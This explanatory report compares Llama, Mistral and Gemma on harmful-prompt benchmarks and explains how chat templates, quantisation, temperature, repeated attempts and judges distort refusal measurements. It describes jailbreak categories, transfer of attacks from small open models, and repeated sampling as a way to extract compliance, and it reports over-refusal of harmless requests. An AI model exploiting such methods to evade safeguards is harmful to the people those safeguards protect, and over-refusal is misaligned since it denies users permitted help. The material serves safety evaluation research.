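# Comparing Llama, Mistral and Gemma on the same harmful prompts: what similar refusals say about shared vulnerabilities

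## What is being compared when models face the same harmful prompts?

An open-weight model is a language model whose maker publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Most people use an instruction-tuned version, which the maker has trained to follow requests and refuse some of them, after first training it to predict text. Researchers test how well a model refuses by sending it a harmful-prompt suite, a fixed list of requests it should refuse, and counting the refusals. They often run the same suite on several models, commonly from Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral and Google DeepMind's Gemma families.

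Some readers take similar patterns of refusal and compliance in models from different companies as a sign of a shared vulnerability, a weakness with a common cause that the same inputs could exploit in all of them. How strongly the similarity supports that conclusion depends on what a refusal is and how a model produces one.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The network processes a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text and does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Given a dangerous question, it may answer, add similar questions, or continue as if writing a forum thread in which somebody objects.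 Developers can still influence safety at this stage by choosing the text. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe output.

After pretraining, the developer does supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network on example conversations that each pair a request with a good response. The network learns to predict the responses, using the same computation as in pretraining but on different text. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, which teaches the model when to refuse and which stock phrases to use.

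In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A common method fits a reward model, which gives every response a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Raters should prefer a refusal when the request is harmful and a helpful answer when it is harmless. These aims conflict, and *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, describes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as the usual side effect. An overcautious model may decline to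 explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

Developers decide what counts as harmful for their own models. The policy for Gemma 4 covers child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Other companies have written similar lists. Lin and colleagues compared the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI and found that both have bans on illegal activity and physical harm at their core. Two companies could therefore train their models to refuse much the same requests without sharing any training data.

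### The Llama, Mistral and Gemma families

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, added instruction-tuned versions with Llama 2, and released the last models in the line, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025. Its newer open-weight models are named Muse. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported the August release of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters. Any comparison in late 2026 that includes a Llama model therefore tests one that is at least a year and a half old, and the result may not hold for Meta's current models.

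Mistral opened a public preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on October 6, 2026, and released the weights at the end of that month. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company was pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks changes to the company's services, listed two smaller models, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, as active in late November.

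Google DeepMind first released Gemma 4, the current Gemma generation, in April 2026. Its models range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify them. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents the 12-billion-parameter version as a model for laptops. By August the family had passed a billion downloads, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026).

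Researchers choose these families partly because of cost. Running several hundred prompts under a dozen attacks on several models produces tens of thousands of responses, which small models can generate on hardware that a university group already owns. The larger members need more hardware. For example, Meta's own desktop demonstration of Muse Spark Open takes two high-end Mac Studios. Many published comparisons use models older and smaller than the current ones, such as Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B.

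A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas companies retire the models they host. For example, ChangeRadar lists July 31, 2026 as the retirement date for Mistral Small 3.2, with Mistral Small 4 as its replacement. A researcher who kept the weights can still repeat an experiment on exactly the same model.

Access to a model's weights matters most for finding the causes of a refusal. With the weights, a researcher can read the model's internal activations while it processes a harmful request, alter them, and see whether the refusal disappears. A hosted model usually returns only text. A hosted service may also filter requests or answers, so an apparent refusal may come from the filter rather than the model. The Gemma Team ran its safety tests without such filters for this reason. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release because it might be used without surrounding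 guardrails, according to the model card quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). The open version of a model may therefore refuse differently from the same company's hosted version.

### The prompt suites

Five suites of harmful requests recur in this research.

- AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023 with a paper on automatically generated attacks, has 520 short harmful instructions. Many are near-duplicates, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse a whole cluster.
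- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only. Its purpose is to compare many attacks and many models under one procedure.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on matching themes. It took over some of the harmful ones from AdvBench and HarmBench.
- StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), has 313 prompts and a scoring method that asks how useful a response would be to somebody with bad intentions, where older methods only looked for a refusal.
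- SORRY-Bench, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), spreads its requests evenly over a fine-grained list of topics, 440 requests over 44 topics in the revised version, so that no single kind of harm dominates the score.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all five. Over-refusal suites are designed to detect this. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) does the same on a larger scale, with 80,000 machine-written prompts that look harmful but are not, including a harder subset of about a thousand. Two models may behave similarly on AdvBench but differently on XSTest if one has learned to recognise harm and the other reacts to alarming words.

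The suites are less independent than their number suggests. Besides borrowing prompts, they tend to draw on the same lists of prohibited uses that guide the models' training. Lin and colleagues mention one benchmark that took 11 risk categories from the policies of OpenAI and Meta, with harmful instructions written for each. Developers have already trained their models to refuse such requests, so some agreement between models is expected regardless of how they work internally.

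### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Most prompts in these suites ask openly for the harmful thing. A jailbreak is an input altered to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Lin and colleagues sort attacks by the ability they exploit. Some use the model's tendency to continue a text already begun. Others use its tendency to follow instructions, including instructions that hide the real request. Others use its capacity to generalise, for instance to languages that safety training hardly covered. A further class alters the model's parameters or activations. Anyone who holds the weights can do that, and some companies also let customers fine-tune the models they host. These attacks change the model rather than the input, so they are not jailbreaks in the sense used here.

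The 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench are plain requests, despite the benchmark's name. They become jailbreaks only when a researcher applies an attack to them. Plain requests test whether a model declines what its developer wanted it to decline, and a model that does very well on them can still fail badly when someone uses an attack to stop it from declining.

### Refusal rate, refusal profile and attack success rate

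A model's refusal rate is the share of prompts in a suite that it refuses. Its refusal profile is the record of which prompts it refuses and which it complies with. The invented example below has five harmful prompts and three models.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | refuses | complies |
| 2 | refuses | complies | refuses |
| 3 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
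| 4 | complies | refuses | complies |
| 5 | complies | complies | refuses |
| Refusal rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three models refuse three of the five prompts, so their refusal rates are equal, but each refuses a different set. Prompt 3 is the only one that all three refuse, and no prompt gets all three to comply. Models A and B both comply with prompt 5, and models A and C both comply with prompt 4, but models B and C never comply with the same prompt. Some overlap would occur by chance at these refusal rates, and researchers use a statistic called kappa to correct for it.

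The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. Lin and colleagues write it as the sum of I(Q) over all requests Q in the test set, divided by the size of the set, where I(Q) is 1 if the model complied with Q and 0 if it did not. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for phrases such as "I am sorry", or another language model, and judges can disagree about the same response. If the judge counts everything short of a refusal as compliance, the ASR is 100% minus the refusal rate, which is 40% for each model in the table. A stricter judge gives a lower ASR, since a response that isn't a refusal can still be evasive, wrong or useless.

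Published comparisons often report only refusal rates. When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it included a chart of average refusal rates on the cyber-related prompts of JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, which tests models acting as agents. Mistral Large 4 refused 97% and Gemma 4 31B 84%. Among three Chinese models, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. These figures come from a company comparing its own product with its competitors', and they cover only one kind of harm.

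The refusal rates also barely limit how much the models' failures could overlap. If two models refuse shares p and q of a suite, the share that both refuse must lie between p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. Mistral Large 4 fails on 3% of the suite and Gemma 4 31B on 16%, so the share that both refuse is between 81% and 84%. A shared vulnerability would show up in the failures, and the prompts that both models fail on could make up anywhere from 0% to 3% of the suite. Even with so many shared refusals, the Gemma model might fail on every prompt that the Mistral model fails on, or on none of them. Higher refusal rates leave less room for models to disagree and fewer failures to compare.

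### From similar refusals to shared attacks

This report tests an inference with two steps. The first is that models from different companies refuse the same harmful prompts and comply with the same ones because of something they have in common. The second is that, because the cause is shared, an attack that works on one model will work on the others. If both steps hold, an attacker could develop a jailbreak at home on a small free model and expect it to work on larger ones, including models whose weights are not public.

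Similar refusals don't necessarily indicate a shared vulnerability. Models may agree because of prompt difficulty, which is how likely models in general are to refuse a given prompt. Nearly any instruction-tuned model will refuse a blatant request for help with a violent crime, so a suite full of such requests will make all models look related. Even if the refusals have a common cause, it may be harmless. Similar company policies can produce similar refusals, but a policy is not a flaw that a jailbreak can exploit. To share such a flaw, the models would have to resemble each other in how they detect harmful requests or in what makes the detection fail, and two models could make the same decisions on plain requests through quite different internal processes. Models with different refusal profiles may also fall to the same jailbreak if it exploits something they all need in order to be useful,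 such as following instructions. Researchers can check for shared vulnerabilities directly by testing whether jailbreaks found on one model work on another.

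## How must a comparison be run for its numbers to mean the same thing?

Two models can get the same attack success rate (ASR) because they behave alike, or because a difference in the testing cancelled out a difference in behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate for all patients who might take the drug.

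The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each attack success rate (ASR) accurately estimates its underlying probability.

Defining that probability requires a rule for what counts as a successful attack, a population of harmful requests, and the attacker's conditions, such as the number of attempts. An experiment only approximates the first two, using a judge for the rule and a prompt suite for the population. Adding prompts reduces random error but doesn't correct for a biased judge or a badly chosen suite. The same applies to refusal profiles, because they consist of the same judged responses.

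### Prompts

A suite can make models look alike if some of its prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 prohibited uses. Even without a jailbreak, these prompts had ASRs of 31% on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B, an early chat model built on Llama. In some categories, the ASRs were 80% to 94%. The rates were this high partly because some of the prompts are harmless. Those on adult content, for example, include a request for tips on adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers.

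Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts on political activities, and presented this as jailbreaks succeeding despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in this category against the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time of the study. They found one prompt where complying would clearly break the policy, two where it clearly would not, and seven that were borderline. Many ask whether the model can do something prohibited but leave out the details it would need to do it, and Llama 3 answered some of these by asking for more information.

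Harmless prompts can make models seem to share weaknesses that they don't. Suppose 20 prompts in a suite of 100 are harmless and every model answers them. Two models each comply with 8 of the remaining 80, independently, so they have about one of those 8 in common by chance. The suite then records 28 failures for each model, and about 21 of them, or three quarters, overlap even though the models share no weakness.

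Comparisons between categories of harm can mislead in a similar way, because researchers rarely check that the prompts in each category are equally difficult. If two models both do worst on adult content, the prompts in that category may be milder.

The wording of harmful requests can change how models compare. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote its 440 requests in 20 ways. Mistral 7B complied with 67% of the original requests, which were written as instructions, while Llama 3 8B complied with 22% and Gemma 7B with 18%. Phrasing them as questions cut the Mistral figure by 13 points and changed the other two by 2 points or less. Translating them into Tamil reversed the order: Gemma complied with 74%, Llama with 55% and Mistral with 18%, because Mistral handled Tamil poorly. AdvBench contains only instructions, so a gap it shows between families may not hold for questions,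 let alone for other languages.

### Chat template and system prompt

An instruction-tuned model takes its input in a fixed format called the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Safety training uses this format, so a model may refuse less reliably without it. A researcher can accidentally leave out the markers by sending only the text of a prompt. The system prompt, usually written by whoever deploys the model, gives general instructions before the user's message.

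Xie and colleagues measured the effect of both on five models. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Correct template, no system prompt | Template markers missing | System prompt stressing safety | System prompt stressing helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 44 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 12 | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 22 | 9 | 11 |
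| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 33 | 19 | 34 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 26 | 11 | 15 |

Removing the template markers tripled compliance in Llama 2 7B and left it unchanged in Llama 3 8B. Without the templates, the gap between Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B grows from 4 points to 18, while the gap between Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B shrinks from 6 points to 2. Omitting the template can therefore make two models look more or less alike than they are when prompted correctly. Xie and colleagues did not run this test on a Mistral model. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, scores each safety benchmark with and without the template, which shows how much each result depends on it.

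The safety prompt lowered compliance in all five models, by 8 to 16 points. The helpfulness prompt halved compliance in Llama 3 8B and hardly affected Llama 3 70B. Other models can be far more sensitive to the system prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research prompts, tested four alternative system prompts on 36 requests. Refusal rates varied by at most 7 points in Anthropic's models and by 27 to 87 points in the others, mostly because one of the prompts explicitly told the model to be restrictive.

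Giving every model the same system prompt is hard because their templates differ. Gemma 2's template has no place for one, so a researcher must either put the text in the user's turn or omit it for every model. Llama's recent templates insert a date, so *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) fixed the date in advance to keep the runs comparable.

### Numerical precision

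Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Many people run quantised copies, which round each weight to fewer bits. Rounding to 4 bits shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. A researcher with one graphics card may run the largest of three models at 4 bits and the other two at 16, and the comparison then includes the effect of the rounding.

Kaya measured that effect by sending 400 prompts that used real-world jailbreak tactics to three small models. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45% of them at 16 bits and 35% at 4 bits, while an 8-bit copy showed no clear change. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B complied more often at 4 bits, but only when Kaya forced its reply to open with the first few tokens of a compliant answer. Qwen3 4B showed no significant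 change in either test.

Kaya then altered the weights at random, by the same amount as the rounding does. These alterations had an average effect close to zero, whereas reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed its effect. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither the Llama model nor the Qwen2.5 one. The direction of the change therefore depends on how a particular tool rounds a particular model and cannot be predicted from the number of bits.

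*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format. Two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, lowered the refusal rate by 62 and 68 percentage points respectively for Llama 3.2 1B, 23 and 21 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 16 and 12 for Mistral 7B. The quality of the models' ordinary answers held steady or improved, so a check of general ability would have missed the problem. By contrast, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma 7B gave safe responses to about 93% of harmful English prompts at full precision and to 93% or 94% under the same two methods. A third method, SmoothQuant, made nearly all of Gemma's output invalid, which a careless judge could count as refusal.

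Quantisation made Llama 3.2 3B refuse less often in Kadadekar's tests, but in Kaya's it made the model comply less often. The studies used different software and prompts, so the results do not directly conflict, but they make a standard correction for 4-bit models unlikely.

Rounding can also change which prompts a model refuses without changing how often it refuses. In Kaya's test with forced openings, the 8-bit copies were labeled differently from the originals on 3% to 10% of prompts, with no significant change in the refusal rate. Qwen2.5 3B complied with 18.0% of prompts at 16 bits and 18.7% at 8 bits, but the labels differed on 9.6% of prompts. These figures imply a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of about 0.68 between a model and a nearly identical copy of itself. A kappa of 0.6 between models from two companies would then be close to the highest this test could show, although it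 looks moderate on a scale that runs to 1. Forced openings put many replies near the boundary between refusing and complying, so labels on plain requests should be more stable.

### Decoding settings and number of samples

The decoding settings determine how the software uses the model's scores for the candidate tokens to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. Otherwise the software draws a token at random, with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the token's score and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes low-scoring tokens more likely.

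Temperature often has little effect on average refusal. Xie and colleagues found that compliance at a temperature of 0.7 differed from compliance under greedy decoding by 1 point for Llama 3 8B, 3 for Gemma 7B and 2 for Mistral 7B. The effect may still vary between model families. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that responses from Llama-based models were always more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while temperature had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. A gap between the two families could therefore depend on the researcher's choice of temperature.

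Results for individual prompts are much less stable than averages. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), labels flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, and it did when Kaya repeated 100 prompts on each of two models. But Chouldechova and colleagues got slightly different texts from settings that should have been equivalent to greedy decoding, possibly because they had spread the model over several graphics cards. *The Instability of Safety* puts the error from taking a single response at 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least three responses per prompt. Many of these flips average out in a refusal rate but not in a refusal profile, so two models with one response per prompt will usually look less alike than they are.

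The number of prompts limits what a comparison can detect. If a model's true ASR is 20%, the rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 points, so a result from 12% to 28% would be unsurprising. Pairing the results by prompt helps. Kaya ran the 16-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 3B on the same prompts and counted only those where the labels differed. The 16-bit copy alone complied with 54 prompts and the 4-bit copy alone with 13, whereas the split would be about even if precision made no difference.

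The maximum response length also matters. Kaya stopped replies after 128 tokens, which cut off 85% of those from the 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B. Many of these opened with something like a refusal and had begun to comply when they were cut off. The judge and a human disagreed on 28% of the cut-off replies and 13% of the complete ones. A short limit may also affect families unequally, since *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) found that Mistral 7B tends to refuse later in its reply than Llama 3.1 8B. HarmBench found that measured ASRs fall as the permitted length increases. Further text rarely makes a harmful answer harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judges make different errors on longer responses.

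### The judge

A judge makes two kinds of error, and their combined effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model truly complies with a share α of requests. The judge flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the responses that comply, and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of those that do not. Correct flags then make up TPR · α of all responses and false alarms make up FPR · (1 − α), so

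expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still misrank them. In their example, both models comply with half of all requests and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the expected ASRs are 46% for model A and 60% for model B. When α is 0.5, accuracy equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 and the ASR equals (TPR + FPR) / 2, so these figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for B. The judge misses more of A's compliance and produces more false positives for B.

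The reverse case, in which models with different true rates get the same measured rate, matters more for claims of resemblance. The following example is this report's own calculation and uses the same error rates. Solving the formula for the true rate gives α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). If both models measure 46%, the true rate is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 for A and 0.16 / 0.60 = 0.27 for B, so A complies almost twice as often as B.

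| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR when both true rates are 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| True rate when both ASRs are 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Judges do vary in this way in practice. Kaya's judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with human labels on 78% of replies from Qwen2.5 3B, 81% from Llama 3.2 3B and 90% from Qwen3 4B. It labelled 21% of the Qwen2.5 replies harmful, while humans labelled 38% harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the choice of judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

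Chae and colleagues ran four judges on responses to the plain JailbreakBench prompts. All four put Llama 3.1 8B at 0%. For Mistral 7B, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service both gave 21%, the StrongREJECT scorer 44% and GPT-4o 49%. The choice of judge didn't change the result for Llama, which refused everything, but it more than doubled the gap between the two families.

Even the wording of the judge's instructions affects the measured rate of harmful responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of a judge's prompt on the same judge model. DeepSeek V3's measured rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation across the six models tested came from rewording that should not have changed the meaning. Using one judge prompt for every model removes this variation, but the judge's error rate can still differ between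 models. To account for that, people have to label some responses from each model separately.

### Refusals in different words

The simplest judge, a list of refusal phrases, counts any response that contains one as a refusal and everything else as compliance. Its accuracy depends on how a model words its refusals, and it works well when the wording is consistent. Kadadekar examined published responses from Llama 2 7B to one jailbreak and found that all 79 refusals opened with "I cannot fulfill your request".

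Mistral's refusals are less uniform. Chae and colleagues collected the most common words in the first sentences of safe responses. Apart from general negatives such as "cannot", these included "fulfill", "accommodate" and "request" for Llama 3.1 8B, and "important", "note", "clarify" and "unethical" for Mistral 7B. A Mistral refusal might begin "It's important to note that this is illegal" and never contain "I can't", but the same opening could also introduce a full answer that comes with a warning.

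A short phrase list misses refusals like these and counts them as compliance. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a list built around "I'm sorry" and "I cannot help with that" found only 36% of the refusals that people had marked among 50 responses, though it never labeled compliance as refusal. A guard model, trained to classify unsafe text, found 84%. In the formula, the list has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.64. If a model complied with 10% of requests, its expected measured ASR would be 0.10 + 0.64 × 0.90, or 68%. A model with the same compliance rate that always refused in the listed words would have a measured ASR of 10%.

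A longer list can cause the opposite error, counting compliant answers as refusals. *MultiTrust* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, includes "it is important to note", "please note" and "however" among its refusal phrases. Suppose a Mistral model complies with 40% of requests and adds one of these phrases to half of its compliant answers. Its ASR under this list would be 20%, the same as that of a Llama model that complies with 20% of requests and adds no warnings.

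The scoring method can greatly change the measured refusal rate. On one 4-bit build of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar found that the refusal rates from phrase matching and a model judge differed by 65 points. Xie and colleagues compared judges with thousands of human labels and measured agreement (kappa) of 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for a Mistral 7B they had trained for the task.

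Model judges are better, but disclaimers can mislead them too. The trained judge in *SORRY-Bench* labelled a tweet containing climate misinformation as a refusal, apparently because a disclaimer followed it. Kadadekar's two judges, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed on about 90% of responses and differed mainly because Claude was stricter about harmful content with disclaimers. If Mistral models add more warnings than Llama models, a lenient judge will make the two families look more alike than they are.

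One way round the problem is to judge a response by whether it delivers what the user wanted, ignoring any claim in it to be refusing or complying. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted responses from 16 models this way into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. Two people applying the written definitions agreed on all 100 test responses, and a GPT-5.5 judge matched their labels on 95. The models complied fully with 17% of the harmful prompts and partly with another 4%. Counting partial answers as compliance would therefore raise the reported rate by about a quarter.

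### Several attempts at one prompt

Once the judge has labelled every response, the researcher has to combine the labels into one rate. If each prompt has several responses, two different measures are both called the attack success rate (ASR): the average share of responses that comply, and the share of prompts for which at least one response complies.

If a model complies with a prompt with probability p on each attempt, it refuses K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K, so it complies at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 0.98, so a prompt that fails 99 times out of 100 is almost certain to succeed at least once in 392 attempts.

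The figure of 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B for their own method, which varies the decoding settings, and 31% for GCG, an attack that adds an automatically optimised string to the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's method had 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 chances per prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while GCG had a single response. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the average success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% under most settings. Higher temperatures spread the compliance over more prompts, giving many that had almost never worked a small chance of success. With a large K, those small chances were enough for many of these prompts to count as successes.

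In another test, they sent Llama 2 7B each of the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues 50 times without a jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one compliant response for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study reached 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts per prompt but with a slightly different judge. Most of the others stayed below 60%. Some of the 160 prompts are the harmless ones described above, so 83% overstates how often the model gave help that its developer would want it to withhold. But those prompts affect the jailbreaks' scores too, and the comparison still suggests that many of the jailbreaks added little to what asking repeatedly achieves.

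Repeated attempts can also create or hide a resemblance between models. If two models comply with each prompt with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10, their ASRs are 1% and 10% with one attempt per prompt, but 98% and almost 100% with 392. The reverse happens if one model always complies with 20 of 100 prompts and never with the rest, while another complies with every prompt one time in five. Both have an ASR of 20% with one attempt, but with 50 attempts the first stays at 20% and the second reaches almost 100%.

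A similar ambiguity arises when a researcher tries several jailbreaks on each prompt. If three jailbreaks each work on a different third of the prompts, the best single jailbreak has an ASR of 33%, but an attacker who can try all three has an ASR of 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies use the label "Top-1" for both figures.

### A protocol for comparing three models

A fair comparison of one Llama, one Mistral and one Gemma model could follow these steps.

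1. Before testing, write down what counts as compliance, including how to treat partial answers and warnings, and how many attempts the attacker gets.
2. Read every prompt and remove those that a model could answer without breaking its developer's policy. Add harmless prompts in a similar style to measure over-refusal.
3. Use each model's own chat template and inspect the finished input to check that the markers are there. Give all three the same system prompt, or none.
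4. Run all three at the precision in which their developers released them. If one has to be quantised, run that copy and its original on a sample of the prompts and report the difference.
5. Keep the temperature and the maximum length the same, with enough room for replies to finish, and collect at least three responses per prompt.
6. Choose a judge that reads the whole response and comes from none of the three families, since some models favour their own output. Have people label a sample from each model without knowing which model wrote it, and use those labels to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR for each model and correct its ASR.
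7. Report the ASR for a single attempt. If the study also allows K attempts, use the same K for every model and attack, and include K attempts with the plain prompt as a baseline.
8. Compare the models prompt by prompt as well as by their rates, and compare each model with a second run of itself. The agreement between two runs of one model shows how much agreement between different models the test could detect.

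## How alike are Llama, Mistral and Gemma on the same prompts?

At least six studies have run models from all three families on the same harmful prompts. Their results range from perfect agreement to gaps of nearly 70 percentage points, largely because the prompts differ. Some are requests that almost any chat model refuses, some fall near the edge of what developers forbid, and some give the model tools or come from an attacker who keeps trying. Other comparisons leave out a family. *The Instability of Safety* collected responses from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, two Qwen models and Mistral 7B, but the final judge never scored the Mistral responses, so the published results omit them.

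### Blatant requests

The models agree most closely on the prompts that are easiest to recognise as harmful. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 prompts asking openly for insults, threats, hate speech and bullying, and sent them to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. They report that all four models refused every prompt, and conclude that refusing explicit requests is a standard outcome of instruction tuning and training on human feedback, regardless of a model's size or licence.

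That conclusion is plausible, but the result can't show whether the models share weaknesses, because there were no failures to compare. The toxicity scores also cast some doubt on the perfect record. Any response with a listed refusal phrase automatically scored 0.05, and Claude Haiku, one of the four models tested, scored the rest from 0 to 1. Mistral averaged 0.085, Llama and Gemma 0.060, and Claude 0.050. Srikantha and colleagues attribute Mistral's higher average to longer, more apologetic refusals. But a refusal with a listed phrase scores 0.05 at any length, so the excess above 0.05 must come from responses without one. Over 30 prompts, Mistral's excess adds up to about one point. A couple of clearly toxic answers would produce that total, and so would a larger number of harmless answers that Claude Haiku scored slightly too high.

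### Harmful and harmless requests together

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, testing 21 open-weight models on four suites and collecting more than seven million responses. They used greedy decoding and each model's own chat template where it had one. For each model, they report the share of harmful prompts to which it gave an unsafe answer, and also the share of harmless prompts it refused. An answer that corrects a hateful premise counts as safe, so a model can have a low rate of unsafe answers without refusing anything.

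The table gives both rates, in percent, for the relevant models. ToxiGen is a collection of roughly 250,000 machine-written statements about demographic groups, and half of the statements are hateful.

| Model | OR-Bench: harmless refused | OR-Bench: harmful answered | XSTest: harmless refused | XSTest: harmful answered | ToxiGen: harmless refused | ToxiGen: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
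| Llama 2 7B | 10.38 | 0.00 | 9.78 | 0.00 | 6.62 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 | 4.22 | 0.00 | 17.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67 | 0.46 | 3.78 | 0.00 | 8.61 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 4.36 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.88 | 0.00 | 4.89 | 0.00 | 5.47 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 13.79 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 3.32 | 0.01 |

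The models in the table look alike on the hateful half of ToxiGen, where none gave an unsafe answer to more than about one prompt in 900. But of the 655 harmful prompts in OR-Bench, Mistral 7B answered about 90, Llama 3 8B two and Gemma 2 9B none. Gemma and the smaller Llama models also refused many harmless prompts, while Mistral refused only about 30 of some 80,000.

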